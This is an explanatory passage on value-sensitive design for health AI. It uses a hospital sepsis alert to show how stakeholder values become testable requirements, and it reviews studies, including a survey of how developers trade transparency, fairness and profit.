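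1. **Conceptual investigation.** The team lists everyone the alert affects, which values are at stake for them and where these values could conflict. The list includes patients without sepsis, who may get needless antibiotics, as well as the nurses who receive the alerts.
2. **Empirical investigation.** The team finds out what these people value and how they work. It could interview patients who have survived sepsis, watch how nurses respond to existing alarms, and ask both groups how many false alerts they would accept to find one more case.
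3. **Technical investigation.** The team examines how the software supports or obstructs these values. It might find that one threshold for the whole hospital suits nobody, and let each ward have its own. It might also show nurses which measurements raised a patient's score, so that they can recognise an alert caused by a faulty sensor.

The surveys in this field are empirical work. A team can use them to correct its assumptions about what professionals care about, but it still has to do the conceptual work of identifying who else is affected. A survey of nurses, for example, would not show what a patient thinks of being woken at night for a blood test.

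Value-sensitive design resembles human-centred design, which adapts a product to the needs of its users, but it also considers the product's effects on society and on people who never use it. In the sepsis example, these people would include future patients who could face resistant infections if the hospital overuses antibiotics.

Few published health AI projects seem to work this way. Long and colleagues searched the medical database PubMed for studies from 2022 to January 2024 that combined AI, design and values. They found 819 articles, reviewed 70 in full and kept nine. Studies qualified if they contained elements of value-sensitive design, even if they did not mention it by name. Most of the nine dealt with values for individuals or professional practice, such as trust and autonomy, and few considered the organisation or society. Six identified values, but only two went on to prototypes.

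The small number doesn't prove that developers ignore values. The review covered one database and about two years, and companies may do such work without publishing it. The search could also have missed studies that never use the word "value", such as one that reduced false alarms because nurses complained about them.

Two projects in the review show what the method can add. In one, researchers asked 17 patients, clinicians and designers about software that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that doctors can ask them about their wishes for future care. The groups disagreed on five issues, including who should see the predictions. The design team then looked for other ways to fit the software into clinical work and made clear that the predictions were only for identifying patients who might need such a conversation.

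The other project involved a phone app that tracks the location of people with dementia. Tracking can help relatives find someone who is lost, but it also lets them monitor that person's movements. Forty-one people, including some with dementia, took part in the project, where they could discuss such conflicts in workshops and help shape the app. A survey of professionals alone would have left out the people with dementia whom the app tracks.

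Collecting views can also reveal wishes that are hard to combine. In another of the nine studies, thirteen obstetric specialists wanted AI to detect patterns beyond human ability and to let them understand how it reached its results. A questionnaire cannot resolve this tension. Designers could build a simpler model or ask the specialists to rely on test results, but either choice would disappoint some of them.

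### Turning values into tests

A value guides design only if someone can check whether a system meets it. An engineer can test whether an alert detects at least 90 percent of sepsis cases in a given hospital, but can't test a requirement that says only "the alert must be safe". The table gives possible requirements for the sepsis alert, with illustrative numbers. A real hospital would have to justify its own.

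| Value | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The alert finds at least 90% of sepsis cases, with no more than 200 false alerts per 1,000 patients | Run it without showing staff the alerts, then compare them with confirmed diagnoses |
| Beneficence | Patients with sepsis get antibiotics at least 30 minutes sooner, and no more of them die | Introduce the alert on randomly chosen wards and compare them with the others |
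| Privacy | No data leave the hospital unless at least five patients share every combination of details | Have an independent team try to identify patients from the exported data |
| Accountability | A named person can explain to a patient within 14 days what the alert showed and how staff responded | Pick 20 past cases at random and try to reconstruct them from the records |
| Patient autonomy | Patients can find out that the hospital uses the alert and ask for a doctor's own assessment | Ask a sample of patients whether they knew this |
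| Clinician autonomy | A doctor can dismiss an alert without asking anyone's permission | Check the software and ask staff whether they feel free to do so |
| Human control | No treatment starts until a professional has examined the patient | Include wrong alerts in a simulation and count how often staff treat anyway |

Human autonomy needs three rows because a system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Safety and beneficence also need separate tests, because an alert could detect 95 percent of cases without helping patients, for example if doctors had already recognised most of them.

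If a hospital tests the alert on too few patients, it cannot be confident that the alert meets the safety requirement. If the alert finds 45 of 50 cases of sepsis, its measured detection rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 96 percent. To estimate a rate near 90 percent to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 140 cases, or some 2,800 patients if 5 percent have sepsis. Checking each ethnic group separately would take several times as many. A small hospital may have to pool results with others, which raises the privacy question again.

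A system can also pass a test without respecting the value behind it. If the hospital measures only whether a named person explains each case within 14 days, it may meet the target by sending patients a standard letter. Repeating the tests and asking patients about their experience would make this easier to detect. *FUTURE-AI* (2025), a guideline that 117 experts from 50 countries developed over two years, gives broader guidance on developing and deploying trustworthy health AI. A hospital would still have to choose the numerical targets and, in doing so, decide how much of one value to give up for another.

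### How developers trade transparency against other aims

Developers make many of these choices before a hospital sees the product. Tovmasyan, Weinstein and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Values tensions and values tradeoffs in the development of healthcare artificial intelligence*, surveyed 185 people who develop health AI about fairness, transparency and profit. In one scenario, a customer reports that an algorithm performs less well for a group such as an ethnic minority. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to spend the next month on each of three responses:

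- warning other customers (transparency);
- pausing deployment to study how the product performs in different groups (fairness);
- designing a marketing strategy around the product's strengths (profit).

Participants then chose the response they considered most beneficial. They also rated how much they valued each aim, how their workplace treated it, and whether they held it for their own reasons or because of outside pressure.

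Developers who valued an aim more were more likely to say they would act on it, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.19, which would account for about 4 percent of the variation in their intentions. Those intentions correlated slightly more strongly, at about 0.25, with workplace norms such as whether the company expects open communication. Colleagues and managers may influence what developers do, though people may also choose employers who share their values.

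How much respondents valued an aim was almost unrelated to whether they chose the matching response when they had to pick one (correlation 0.01). This resembles the gap between stated priorities and choices in the previous section. Tovmasyan and colleagues expected developers who personally identified with a value to hold to it when it conflicted with another, but found no evidence of this.

Surprisingly, developers who felt more able to act on a value were slightly less likely to say they would. Tovmasyan and colleagues suggest that people who feel in control may see less need to change anything. The link was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for employment, seniority and years in the role.

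The study measured intentions, and developers may promise more openness in a questionnaire than they would show with a sale at stake. Respondents were 28 on average and had spent about two years in the role, so many may never have decided whether to tell customers about a fault. The study also measured profit indirectly, by asking how important it was to be very successful at work, which someone could want because they hope to build fairer software.

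These results make it risky to rely on developers' values alone to reveal bias. A hospital buying the sepsis alert could instead require transparency in the contract. The vendor would have to report detection rates for each major patient group before the sale, and tell every customer within 30 days if it learns that the alert misses more cases in one group. The hospital could check the reported rates against its own patients' results. The 30-day rule is harder to enforce, because a vendor that hides a fault also hides when it learned of it, so hospitals would need to compare their results with one another.
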